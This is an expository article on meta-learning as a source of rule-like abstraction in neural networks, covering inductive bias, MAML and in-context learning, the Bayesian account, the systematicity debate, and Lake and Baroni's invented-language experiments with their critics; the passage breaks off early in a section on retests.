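# Meta-learning as a source of abstraction in neural networks, compared with explicit symbolic methods

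## What meta-learning is, and what it is supposed to replace

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a machine-learning system on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning new ones. The system is usually a neural network, which consists of many simple connected units whose connection strengths, called weights, change during training. Researchers have worked on meta-learning since the 1980s, and it bears on an older dispute about abstraction, the ability to apply a rule or concept regardless of the particular items involved. A long tradition in artificial intelligence and cognitive science holds that abstraction requires explicit rules, which a researcher writes down as a grammar, a logic or a computer program. Meta-learning is a rival route to the same behaviour, in which researchers write no rules into the network. They train it on many small problems,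 each of which follows some rule, and hope that it will then handle new problems in a rule-like way.

### Why a few examples never fix a rule

Suppose someone tells a learner that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asks which other strings are valid. One learner might guess "3,4 -> 5", because the first string looks like counting. Another might guess "3,4 -> 3", because valid strings may share characters with the first one. Both guesses fit the evidence. This example comes from a review by Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

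More examples rule out some hypotheses, but several can still fit. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) ask what follows 1, 2, 3, 4 and answer 29. The formula $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for $t = 1$ to $4$, and 29 for $t = 5$. Most people would say 5, but nothing in the four numbers favours that answer, so the preference comes from the learner.

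Such a preference is called an inductive bias. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, uses the textbook definition, which is any influence on a system's conclusion other than the data. Every learner needs an inductive bias, and none is good for all purposes. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, cite the theorem that no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. Preferring 5 to 29 helps only because counting comes up more often than that particular polynomial.

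Bias matters most when data are scarce. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. They take this gap as evidence that the models lack human-like biases. Symbolic methods rely on a researcher to supply a better bias by hand, while meta-learning tries to learn one from many problems of the relevant kind.

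### Training on whole learning problems

Ordinary supervised training adjusts a network until it reproduces one set of input–output pairs, in the hope that it will also do well on a separate test set. Many functions can fit the same pairs, and the network's generic biases determine which one it learns. That function often generalizes badly when there are few pairs or when the test combines familiar parts in new ways.

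In meta-learning, a whole exercise of this kind becomes a single training item, called an episode. Each episode has a support set of a few solved examples and some queries, which are questions following the same rule that the network must answer. The episodes come from a task distribution, often a grammar or program that generates new ones on demand. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with visual categories. The support set contains a few images marked "yes" or "no" for membership in a new category, and the queries ask about other images. If the right answers always go by shape, the network should develop a bias towards shape. If the query answers are changed to go by colour, the same images should teach it a bias towards colour.

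Written out, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average query loss over episodes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)} \left[ \frac{1}{|Q_T|} \sum_{(x,y) \in Q_T} \ell\big(f_\theta(x, S_T),\, y\big) \right]$$

$T$ is an episode from the task distribution $p(T)$, $S_T$ is its support set, $Q_T$ is its set of queries, and $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is. The model learns from the support examples, but the loss is computed only on the queries, so what would be test error in ordinary learning becomes the training signal. The final evaluation uses tasks held out from training.

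### Two ways of adapting

A network can adapt to the support set by changing its weights, or it can keep its weights and take the support set as part of its input.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, took the first route. Their method, MAML for short, looks for a starting point from which a little ordinary learning goes a long way. For each sampled task it takes a step of gradient descent, a small change of the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, using the support examples:

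$$\theta'_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_T(\theta)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. MAML then measures the loss of the adapted weights on fresh examples from the same task, and moves the starting point so as to reduce that loss across tasks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_T \mathcal{L}_T(\theta'_T), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_T \mathcal{L}_T(\theta'_T)$$

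The step within a task is called the "inner loop", and the update to the starting point is called the "outer loop". The full calculation needs second derivatives because the outer gradient is computed by differentiating through the inner gradient step. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that drops the second derivatives and needs less computation.

A toy example shows how MAML differs from training on all the tasks at once. Suppose a model has one weight and two tasks, with losses $\theta^2$ and $3(\theta-4)^2$. Ordinary training on both settles at $\theta = 3$, where the total loss is 12. One step on each task from there, with a step size of 0.1, reduces the total to 6.24. MAML settles at about $\theta = 1.71$. Its total loss is higher before adaptation, at 18.6, but falls to 4.39 after one step on each task. The second task has the steeper loss, so a single step moves the weight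 a larger fraction of the way to that task's optimum, and the starting point can be closer to the first task's optimum. Updating a model's weights on a new task's own examples, as MAML does, is also called test-time training.

The second way, in-context learning, does not change the weights. The network receives the query $x$ and the support set $D$ as one input and computes $f_\theta(x, D)$. What it learns about the new task exists only in its internal activity and disappears with the input. Large language models also learn in context. They are trained to predict the next piece of text, but they can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which Griffiths and colleagues regard as a form of meta-learning. The best-known attempt to meta-learn grammar-like behaviour also used in-context learning, with a network that reads a few phrases of an invented language before it interprets new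 ones.

### Why the result approaches Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference gives each hypothesis a prior probability, raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis accounts for the data, and predicts by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by their updated probabilities. Ortega and colleagues showed that a network with memory, trained on the objective above with the usual logarithmic loss, approaches the same predictions without explicitly carrying out those steps.

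The task distribution first draws a hidden rule $h$ with probability $P(h)$, and then a support set $S$ and a query that follow the rule. The network receives $S$ and the query $x$ but never $h$. Its loss is $-\log q(y \mid x, S)$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the right answer $y$. Now gather all the episodes that happen to show the same support set and the same query. Their hidden rules differ, and so may their right answers, but the network has no means of telling them apart and must give one set of probabilities for the whole group. If a fraction $p(y)$ of the group has the answer $y$, the average loss is

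$$-\sum_y p(y) \log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y) + \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the group. Provided that the choice of query gives nothing away about the rule, those frequencies are

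$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_h P(h \mid S)\, P(y \mid x, h), \qquad P(h \mid S) \propto P(h)\, P(S \mid h)$$

This is the Bayesian posterior prediction, which weights each rule's answer by how common the rule is in the task distribution and how well it accounts for the support set.

Suppose that every episode opens with one item marked "yes". In 90% of episodes the category is everything of the same shape as that item, and in the other 10% it is everything of the same colour. If the item is a red circle and the query is a blue circle, the correct answer is "yes" in 90% of episodes and "no" in the rest. A network that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325, in natural logarithms. A probability of 0.99 reduces the loss slightly when the answer is "yes" but increases it much more when the answer is "no", so the average rises to 0.470. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.693.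 Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.9, and its bias for shape simply reflects the 90–10 split of its episodes.

A second example can confirm the bias or overturn it. If we add a red square marked "no" to the support set, the colour rule is ruled out because it predicts "yes", and the ideal answer for the blue circle rises to 1. If 5% of the support labels are wrong, each example is weaker evidence. A red square marked "yes" then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 under the shape rule and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 under the colour rule, so the shape rule keeps a probability of 0.32 even though the example contradicts it.

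Binz and colleagues apply the argument to predicting the length of an insect. A biologist has found three members of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Species means average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Exact Bayesian inference predicts a length of about 13.8 cm for the next insect, slightly below the average of the three measurements (14.3 cm), because very long species are rare. After meta-training on simulated species, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward, closely matched the exact predictions.

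Other tests examine the network's internal states. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells to predict tosses of a coin of unknown bias, in sequences of ten. An ideal predictor needs only the running counts of heads and tails. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states, the states formed nearly the same lattice as those counts. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that recurrent networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the ideal agent and had approximately equivalent internal states.

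The argument, and the later work built on it, depends on several conditions. The network must be expressive enough to represent the ideal answer, which it usually is. Training must also find that answer. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees this, although in practice the match is often close. The true rule must also belong to the task distribution. If size never defines a category in training, a rule based on size has a prior of zero, and the argument gives no guarantee for a test that uses one. Inputs longer than any in training are another weak spot, because performance on them depends on how the network extrapolates.

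Meta-learning has the advantage of needing only samples. Nobody has to write down the prior or compute with it, so any process that can generate episodes will do, including a symbolic one. Ortega and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the hypotheses are all computer programs and a program of $l$ bits has a prior of $2^{-l}$, so a program ten bits longer than another is about a thousand times less likely. A network that trained perfectly on such episodes would have the same bias toward short programs without containing a program in any obvious sense.

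### Rules written as programs

A symbolic method stores its rules explicitly and applies them by fixed operations. For the earlier example "1,2 -> 3", it could use a tiny programming language that contains only `a` and `b` (the two numbers on the left), the constants 1, 2 and 3, and addition. A small language made for one kind of task is called a domain-specific language, or DSL. Program search goes through candidate programs in the DSL and keeps those that reproduce the given examples.

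If the search starts with the shortest programs, it first finds `3`, which gives 3 whatever the input. Next it finds the programs with one addition: `a + b`, `a + 2`, `b + 1` and `1 + 2`. For the input 3,4 these five programs give 3, 7, 5, 5 and 3. Both of the earlier guesses are among the results, but the search picks "3,4 -> 3" because `3` is the shortest program. Once "3,4 -> 5" joins the examples, only `a + 2` and `b + 1` still fit, and they give different outputs for 2,7 (4 and 8). Program search, like any other learner, has an inductive bias. It comes from the language and the search order, both of which a person chose.

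In return, the program is exact. `b + 1` works for numbers of any size, and anyone can read it and see why. The drawback is that the number of programs to search grows quickly. This toy language has 25 programs with one addition and almost 49 million with ten, if order counts. The search also cannot find a rule that needs multiplication. In neuro-symbolic methods, a neural network might rank the candidates so that the promising ones are tried first, while an explicit program checker runs them against the examples. Variants of this approach have a long history on the ARC puzzles, which give a few solved examples of a transformation on coloured grids.

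Some researchers still defend explicit symbolic methods. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence involves far more than language, and calls for adding Bayesian models and probabilistic programs, which are programs that include random choices.

### Do networks need symbols?

The classic argument against replacing symbols with neural networks is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They compared networks, which they called Connectionist models, with "Classical" systems modelled on the ordinary computer. In a Classical system, representations have parts, so the representation of "P and Q" contains the representation of P. Operations depend on this structure, so one rule can derive A from any expression of the form "A and B".

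Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence was the systematicity of thought. Native speakers who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might understand only one of them. If sentences and thoughts consist of reusable parts, anyone who has one ability also has the other. In the networks they described, each node is a unit without internal structure, and the node for one sentence is independent of the node for the other.

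Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic, since a designer could always add the second node wherever the first occurs. They objected that nothing in the architecture enforces this, so a theory of mind based on networks doesn't explain why systematicity is everywhere. They also accepted that a network could implement a Classical system, but then the Classical system would be the theory of thinking and the network only its hardware. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, centres on the resulting dilemma that a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or stops being an alternative to symbols.

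The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the replies. David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, because it would rule out systematicity even in a network that implements a Classical system, and the brain is a network. Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley made a point that seems more damaging, that Classical systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A rule system can recognise "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John" if someone wrote its rules that way. The toy language above would have the same problem if it allowed conditions, because "if `a` is 1, answer 3" would be a legal program. Both architectures need something further to select the systematic solutions.

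Meta-learning could partly supply the enforcement of generalisation that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing from neural networks. An episode can test exactly the generalisation that ordinary training does not require, so the loss penalises every network that fails to make it. This is weaker than the enforcement they wanted, because it covers only the task distribution and the optimiser may stop before it finds a network that generalises as required.

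Griffiths and colleagues conclude from the success of meta-learning and large language models that grammars, logic and programs describe the problem that minds and networks solve. In their view, the mechanism that solves it may be a network that only approximates these formal descriptions. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like, and the algorithmic level covers the processes and representations that produce the solution. Marr's example was flight: aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how they do it. Griffiths and colleagues compare grammars, logic and programs to the aerodynamics.

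Griffiths and colleagues argue in part that systematic, productive and fast-learning behaviour is no longer evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, because networks now show enough of it. They do not claim that networks match people, since small changes of wording or capitalisation can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Nor do they dismiss symbols, because the networks behave like this only after training on data from symbolic systems such as language, code and formal grammars. A defender of symbols can reply that if the training data must already have the structure, meta-learning explains how a network acquires it but not where it came from. Griffiths and colleagues list as an open question whether a more childlike course of experience could produce the same abilities.

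They also leave open the possibility that networks behave symbolically because training has built something like a symbol system inside them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also co-wrote the 2025 review, gives new evidence for this. If a sentence is represented by adding up one vector, or list of numbers, per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" come out the same, because addition ignores order. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested a scheme that combines each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding. They fitted this scheme to the internal vectors of small networks and seven large language models, and replacing the original vectors with the fitted ones changed the models' behaviour little. When they edited a vector to move "clever" from the doctor to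 the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The scheme also worked for pairings of word and role that they had not used to fit it.

That is close to the structured representation that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lacked. It is better evidence for the first half of their definition, that representations have parts, than for the second, that every operation on a representation respects its parts. The structure also came from training, so a network trained differently might not have it.

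## An invented language learned from fourteen examples

The best-known attempt to get rule-like behaviour out of meta-learning uses a made-up language of seven words. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small network on 100,000 such languages, one per episode. They then gave it a new language, with the same fourteen examples that human volunteers had learned from, and compared the answers. They called the procedure meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Compositionality here means the ability to understand new combinations of known parts, as a child who has learned "skip" also understands "skip backwards". Lake and Baroni presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but several critics dispute that it is one.

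### Where ordinary training fails

The work grew out of a failure that Baroni and Lake had documented in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). That paper introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Recurrent networks did almost perfectly when the researchers divided the commands at random between training and test. In another experiment, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in all their combinations, about 13,000 commands in total. On the roughly 7,000 test commands that used "jump" in a longer phrase, such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%. The training loss does not penalise a network for treating "jump" as a special case, because the training set never combines "jump" with other words.

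In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) found that networks had the same weakness with new combinations of familiar words, such as "around right" after training on "around left". Another SCAN test, the length split, trains networks on commands that need at most 22 actions and tests them on commands that need 24 to 28. Baroni and Lake suspected that such failures help explain why networks need so much data, whereas a person who learns a new adjective can immediately use it in any number of sentences.

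*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) turned SCAN into a meta-learning problem. In each episode, Lake shuffled the meanings of the four verbs, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. Words such as "twice" kept their meanings. Because the verbs' meanings kept changing, his recurrent network had to look them up in an external memory that stored the support examples. Lake left the correct assignment of verbs to actions out of training. At test time he loaded four examples into memory, one for each verb with its real meaning, and the network got 99.95% of the "jump" commands right. The same network without the memory, trained in the ordinary way, got 0.03%. On "around right" the scores were 99.96% and 0.0%. Both did poorly on the length split, with 16.64% for meta-learning and 7.71% for ordinary training.

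To make the network use its memory, Lake also had to add a loss term that required it to reproduce the outputs of the support examples. Without this term, accuracy on "jump" fell to 5.43%, because the network learned the fixed words and ignored the changing ones. When he enlarged the set of verbs from 4 to 24, the network reached 99.48% without the extra term, because there were too many assignments for it to succeed unless it used the memory. Lake conceded that the network could handle variables only in a limited way, since it could bind a word to a new meaning only if every word and every action had appeared in training.

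### One episode

In SCAN, "twice" always means the same thing, so a network can store its meaning in the weights. In Lake and Baroni's invented languages, any word can change its meaning between episodes, including the words for operations such as "three times" or "swap", so the network can't rely on stored meanings. Lake and Baroni also dropped the special memory and used a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, in which each position in the input can use information directly from every other position.

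Lake and Baroni print one version of the test language in their supplement. The table regroups its fourteen support examples, with Y, R, P and G standing for yellow, red, pink and green circles.

| Type of phrase | Support examples |
|---|---|
| Colour words alone | dax → Y; fep → R; blicket → P; gazzer → G |
| With "wif" | blicket wif → PPP; dax wif → YYY |
| With "zup" | blicket zup fep → PRP; fep zup dax → RYR |
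| With "kiki" | blicket kiki fep → RP; dax kiki blicket → PY |
| With two operations | blicket wif kiki fep → RPPP; blicket kiki fep wif → RRRP; fep kiki dax zup blicket → YPYR; fep zup dax kiki blicket → PRYR |

"Wif" repeats the colour before it three times. "Zup" places the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides. The phrases with two operations show how the operations nest. The example "fep zup dax kiki blicket" gives PRYR, so "kiki" must split the phrase before any other operation applies. If "zup" worked on the result of "dax kiki blicket", which is PY, it would put red on both sides and give RPYR.

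Written as rules, the three operations are

$$u_1\ \text{wif} \to u_1\,u_1\,u_1 \qquad u_1\ \text{zup}\ u_2 \to u_1\,u_2\,u_1 \qquad x_1\ \text{kiki}\ x_2 \to x_2\,x_1$$

where $u$ stands for a single colour word and $x$ for any string of one or more words. A rule applies only if its left side matches the whole phrase. The parts on its right side then go through the rules again, until only colours remain. One more rule, which the example below does not need, places the outputs of neighbouring words side by side from left to right.

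The query "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif" matches the "kiki" rule, with $x_1$ = "gazzer zup fep" and $x_2$ = "dax wif". It does not match the "wif" rule, which allows just one colour word before "wif", or the "zup" rule, which needs a single colour word on each side. Under the "kiki" rule, the answer is the output of "dax wif" followed by the output of "gazzer zup fep". The "wif" rule turns "dax wif" into YYY and the "zup" rule turns "gazzer zup fep" into GRG, so the complete answer is YYYGRG.

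This query has six words, three operations and six circles, while no support example has more than five words, two operations or four circles. The word "gazzer" appears in all ten queries but only on its own in the support examples. It has the same role as "jump" in SCAN.

The transformer receives the query and all fourteen examples as one string, with separators between them, and writes its answer one circle at a time. It never receives the rules. Its roughly 1.4 million weights stay fixed during the test, so all adaptation happens in context.

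### What people do with the examples

*Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) first reported the human data. The study recruited thirty people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned words to colours and operations for each participant. Each of the first three stages taught one operation from two examples. The final stage showed all fourteen examples and tested phrases that combined operations. In every stage, participants had to reproduce the examples, with feedback, before taking the test. The examples stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory. The response panel offered six colours, two of which never occurred in the examples, so participants could not find an answer by elimination.

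The analysis excluded five people who failed the attention checks, leaving 25. Their answers matched the rules exactly in 80.7% of cases. Someone who knew that an answer had two circles and guessed the colours would be right 2.8% of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, participants scored 72.5%. Including everyone lowers overall accuracy to 72.0%, which is still far above that of ordinary networks. Lake and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the fourteen examples, and none averaged more than 2.5% on the queries. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on the same examples and even used the test queries to choose the best moment to stop training, but all ten runs scored 0%.

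People's mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of them, the participant gave one circle for each word, as if "wif" were just another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on phrases with the swapping operation, the participant treated the swapping word as an operation but kept the original order. Lake and Baroni call the second error iconic concatenation, because the order of the circles mirrors the order of the words.

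In a separate experiment that tested such habits directly, Lake and Baroni showed 29 people seven phrases built from five unknown words, with no examples, and asked for plausible guesses. Of the participants, 62.1% gave one circle per word, 79.3% kept the order of the words, and 93.1% gave every phrase a different answer. The last habit is related to mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings, which psychologists know from studies of children. Just over half (58.6%) followed all three habits.

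### A grammar that writes grammars

To train the network, Lake and Baroni needed many different languages, and they generated them with a meta-grammar, which is a grammar whose products are grammars. For each episode it pairs four words with four colours and invents three operations. An operation takes either one argument, which comes before the operation word, or two, which come on either side of it. Each argument is either a single colour word or a phrase of any kind. The result is a random sequence of up to eight of these arguments. One rule from a training episode was

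$$u_1\ \text{lug}\ x_1 \to x_1\,u_1\,x_1\,u_1\,u_1$$

If $u_1$ is red and $x_1$ translates to blue and green (written BG), the output is BGRBGRR. Once the three operations are defined, the program samples phrases of up to eight words whose outputs have at most eight circles. It uses fourteen of these phrases as support examples and ten as queries.

These settings limit which operations can appear in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that an operation could repeat a colour five times in training but never nine. Lake and Baroni excluded any grammar that matched the test language under a renaming of words and colours. But this filter applied to whole grammars, so each of the three test operations could still occur in training alongside other operations.

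Lake and Baroni therefore also looked for operations that no training episode had used. They found 26, each with a result eight arguments long, the maximum length, and built 130 new episodes around them. Their three best models applied the new operations correctly more than 99% of the time. Longer arguments would have exceeded the maximum length, so every query applied the new operation to single colour words. The experiment shows that the network can put new words into an unfamiliar pattern, but it did not test whether the network can nest one new operation inside another.

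The loss has the same extra term as in 2019. Along with the ten queries, the network must answer the fourteen support phrases, whose outputs it could copy from its input. Lake and Baroni report that this is important for successful training. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues retrained the model for a critical retest, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026), and found that accuracy on new phrases fell from about 95% to 69% without the term.

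Some targets contain deliberate mistakes, because Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour, errors included. In 80% of cases, the target is the answer the rules give. In the other 20%, it comes from a procedure based on the errors people make. Half of the time, this procedure replaces each word with one circle. Otherwise it applies the rules, but each two-argument operation has a 50% chance of having its arguments reversed. For a swapping operation like "kiki", a reversal restores the original order, which produces the iconic concatenation error.

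The recipe sometimes produces the right answer by chance. For a phrase such as "fep kiki gazzer", the rules supply the target in 80% of cases, and in another 5% the recipe happens to apply the rules without a reversal, which is also correct. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards the frequencies of the targets, so a well-trained network should give the correct answer a probability of about 0.85 and spread the rest over human-like mistakes. Taking its most probable answer gives regular behaviour, while sampling from its probabilities gives errors at roughly the human rate.

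### Which model best predicts people

Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times from different random starting points. The best run answered every query correctly when they took its most probable answer. The ten runs averaged 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. When they sampled answers from the best run, 82.4% were correct, compared with 80.7% for people. On the longer answers, the network scored 77.8% and people scored 72.5%.

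The close match in overall accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers had set the error rate in the training data. The kinds of error match less well. Of the network's errors, 56.3% gave one circle per word, more than twice the human share. On phrases with the swapping operation, 13.8% of its errors kept the original order, compared with 23.3% for people. The correlation of 0.788 between the network's accuracy and human accuracy across the ten queries is better evidence of similarity, because nobody had built the difficulty of individual queries into the training targets.

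For the formal comparison Lake and Baroni used the log-likelihood of the human answers. They took the probability that a model gave to each circle in each person's answer and added up the logarithms. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a better fit. Every model could also lapse into random guessing at a rate $\lambda$, fitted to the data, so that the probability of a symbol $s$ was

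$$P(s) = (1-\lambda)\,P_M(s) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}$$

Here $P_M$ is the model's own prediction, and $S$ contains the six colours and a marker for the end of the answer. Random guessing gives each of these seven symbols a probability of 1/7, so its score of −1,926.5 means the human answers contain 990 symbols. Dividing the other scores by 990 gives an average log-probability per symbol, which the table shows converted back into a probability.

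| Model | Fourteen-example task | Average probability per symbol | Task without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −1,926.5 | 0.14 | −1,547.0 |
| MLC trained only to copy support examples | −1,586.4 | 0.20 | −1,341.4 |
| Transformer with ordinary training | −1,264.7 | 0.28 | |
| Correct grammar with random lapses | −538.8 | 0.58 | |
| MLC trained on correct answers only | −496.9 | 0.61 | −1,218.3 |
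| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | 0.70 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC | −358.1 | 0.70 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained on both tasks | −349.2 | 0.70 | −635.7 |

The correct grammar alone predicts people's responses rather badly, because it can treat their systematic mistakes only as random noise. Once Lake and Baroni added the same process for producing errors that they had used for the network's targets, the symbolic model matched MLC. They call this natural, since both models contain the rules and the same biases. But they gave the symbolic model the correct grammar, while the network had to infer it from the fourteen examples.

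MLC clearly leads only on the task without examples, where the researchers trained it on most participants' answers and scored its predictions for the rest. The symbolic model had only the three biases the researchers had written into it and could not learn any other pattern in the answers. The gap of more than 300 points shows how easily a network learns regularities that nobody has described in advance. It is weaker evidence against symbolic models in general, because the comparison included none that could learn further patterns from the same answers.

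MLC is a model of what adults can do. Lake and Baroni say that practising on a long series of related grammars is not a plausible account of how children acquire this ability. They suggest only that incentive and practice might improve the skill in children too. The volunteers had no such practice on invented grammars, although they had used language all their lives.

Lake and Baroni also tried the task on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, without special training for it. It got 58.0% right when one prompt contained all ten queries and the phrases were sorted by the length of their answers. It got 39.0% with one query per prompt and 14.0% with the phrases in random order. These figures are from 2023 and don't describe later models.

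### SCAN, COGS and the problem of length

Lake and Baroni then returned to older benchmarks, SCAN and *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020). In COGS, a model must translate English sentences into logical formulas. Standard networks in 2020 scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16–35% on sentences that required new combinations of familiar words and structures.

For these benchmarks, Lake and Baroni took episodes from the ordinary training data instead of writing a meta-grammar, and shuffled word meanings in 95% of them. In SCAN they shuffled the verbs and directions. In COGS they shuffled words within classes such as common nouns (406 words) and proper names (103 words), so that "driver" might stand for a pillow in one episode. The network had to work out each episode's word meanings from ten support examples in SCAN and eight in COGS. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for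 the same transformer with and without meta-learning.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, ordinary test commands | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, "jump" in new phrases | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, ordinary test sentences | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| COGS, familiar structures with words in new roles | 6.08 | 0.87 |

The gain is large on SCAN but smaller on COGS, where by 2023 a well-trained ordinary transformer already made few errors of this type. The figure for words in new roles covers 18 of the 21 kinds of generalization in COGS. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes these lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three kinds require sentence structures absent from the training set, and MLC got all of those sentences wrong, along with every command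 in SCAN's length split.

Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to productivity, the capacity to build ever longer and more complex expressions, which they regard as largely distinct from systematicity. That distinction is less reassuring to someone who wants a network to have learned the rules themselves, because a rule for "twice" still works when a command needs 24 actions instead of 22.

The network did well in the invented language on answers longer than any support example, but it failed on SCAN's length split. The difference lies in the answer lengths covered in training. The longest test answers in the invented language had six circles, and the training episodes included answers of up to eight. In SCAN's length split, the test commands need more actions than any command in training.

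Lake and Baroni make the same distinction. They write that MLC works when a new episode is "in-distribution with respect to the training episodes", even if the episode's queries go beyond its support examples. Meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to generalize to kinds of episodes it was not trained on.

Lake and Baroni's supplement has a small example of this limit. They showed 22 people what some words meant, then asked them what an unknown word meant. People usually chose a colour that had no name yet, but less often when the examples contradicted this habit or when many colours were available. Overall, 68.2% of their answers followed the habit. The network trained on both earlier tasks followed it in 98.0% of its answers, whatever the examples showed. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on the people's answers, it followed the habit 68.6% of the time. They concluded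 that the network could capture such subtleties but "must be optimized for the kinds of generalizations it will be asked to make".

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020), an earlier review of methods for SCAN and COGS, objected that meta-learning for SCAN needs extra training data from grammars already known to be close to the target. Shuffling words needs only a rough division of words into classes, which Lake and Baroni think a learner could get from how words are distributed in text. But whoever chooses the classes decides which generalizations the network will practise. For COGS, the researchers went further and occasionally replaced common nouns with proper names during training, to prepare the network for test sentences that make such substitutions.

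*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye et al., 2020) applies a hybrid method to the same kind of invented language. Its network writes out grammars instead of answers, and a search then looks for a proposed grammar that reproduces the support examples. That grammar's rules produce the answers. A correct grammar works for phrases of any length, and the method's accuracy did not drop as the queries grew longer, while that of the purely neural baselines did. The method also reached perfect scores on SCAN, including on the length split. However, it too relies on carefully designed meta-training, and it can only find grammars that fit the format its designers chose.

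## The same network tested with changed rules

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who had argued with Fodor over neural networks since the 1980s, called Lake and Baroni's result a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic" (quoted in the philosophy paper *Explainability Through Systematicity*). Two groups of critics then tested the same network after changing things that Lake and Baroni had kept fixed, such as the length of the phrases and the form of the rules. One group is Goodale and Mascarenhas in Paris. The other, in Darmstadt, published a short critique in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) and then a much larger study by Willkomm and colleagues. Both groups conclude that the network does not apply rules as rules. Some of their evidence only confirms limits that Lake and Baroni had already stated, but some of it goes further.

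### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned rules. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new episodes from the same generator as the training episodes. Behavioural evidence comes from changing one feature of the problem, such as the position of the operation word, and checking whether the network still applies the rule its support examples demonstrate. Grammar-level evidence would require recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal states and showing that this grammar accounts for the network's answers.

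The study covers only benchmark and behavioural evidence. Such evidence can show that a network fails to apply rules systematically, but not that it succeeds, because a network can also give correct answers without applying the rules.

The researchers retrained Lake and Baroni's transformer on the same 100,000 episodes. For comparison, they also trained a recurrent network with an external memory, like the one Lake had used in 2019. They tested the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released as well, and these showed similar weaknesses. The figures below are for the retrained transformer unless another network is named.

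### How new the test grammars were

Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 validation episodes with 2,000 queries in total. The retrained transformer answered 95.2% of them correctly, and the recurrent network 87.8%.

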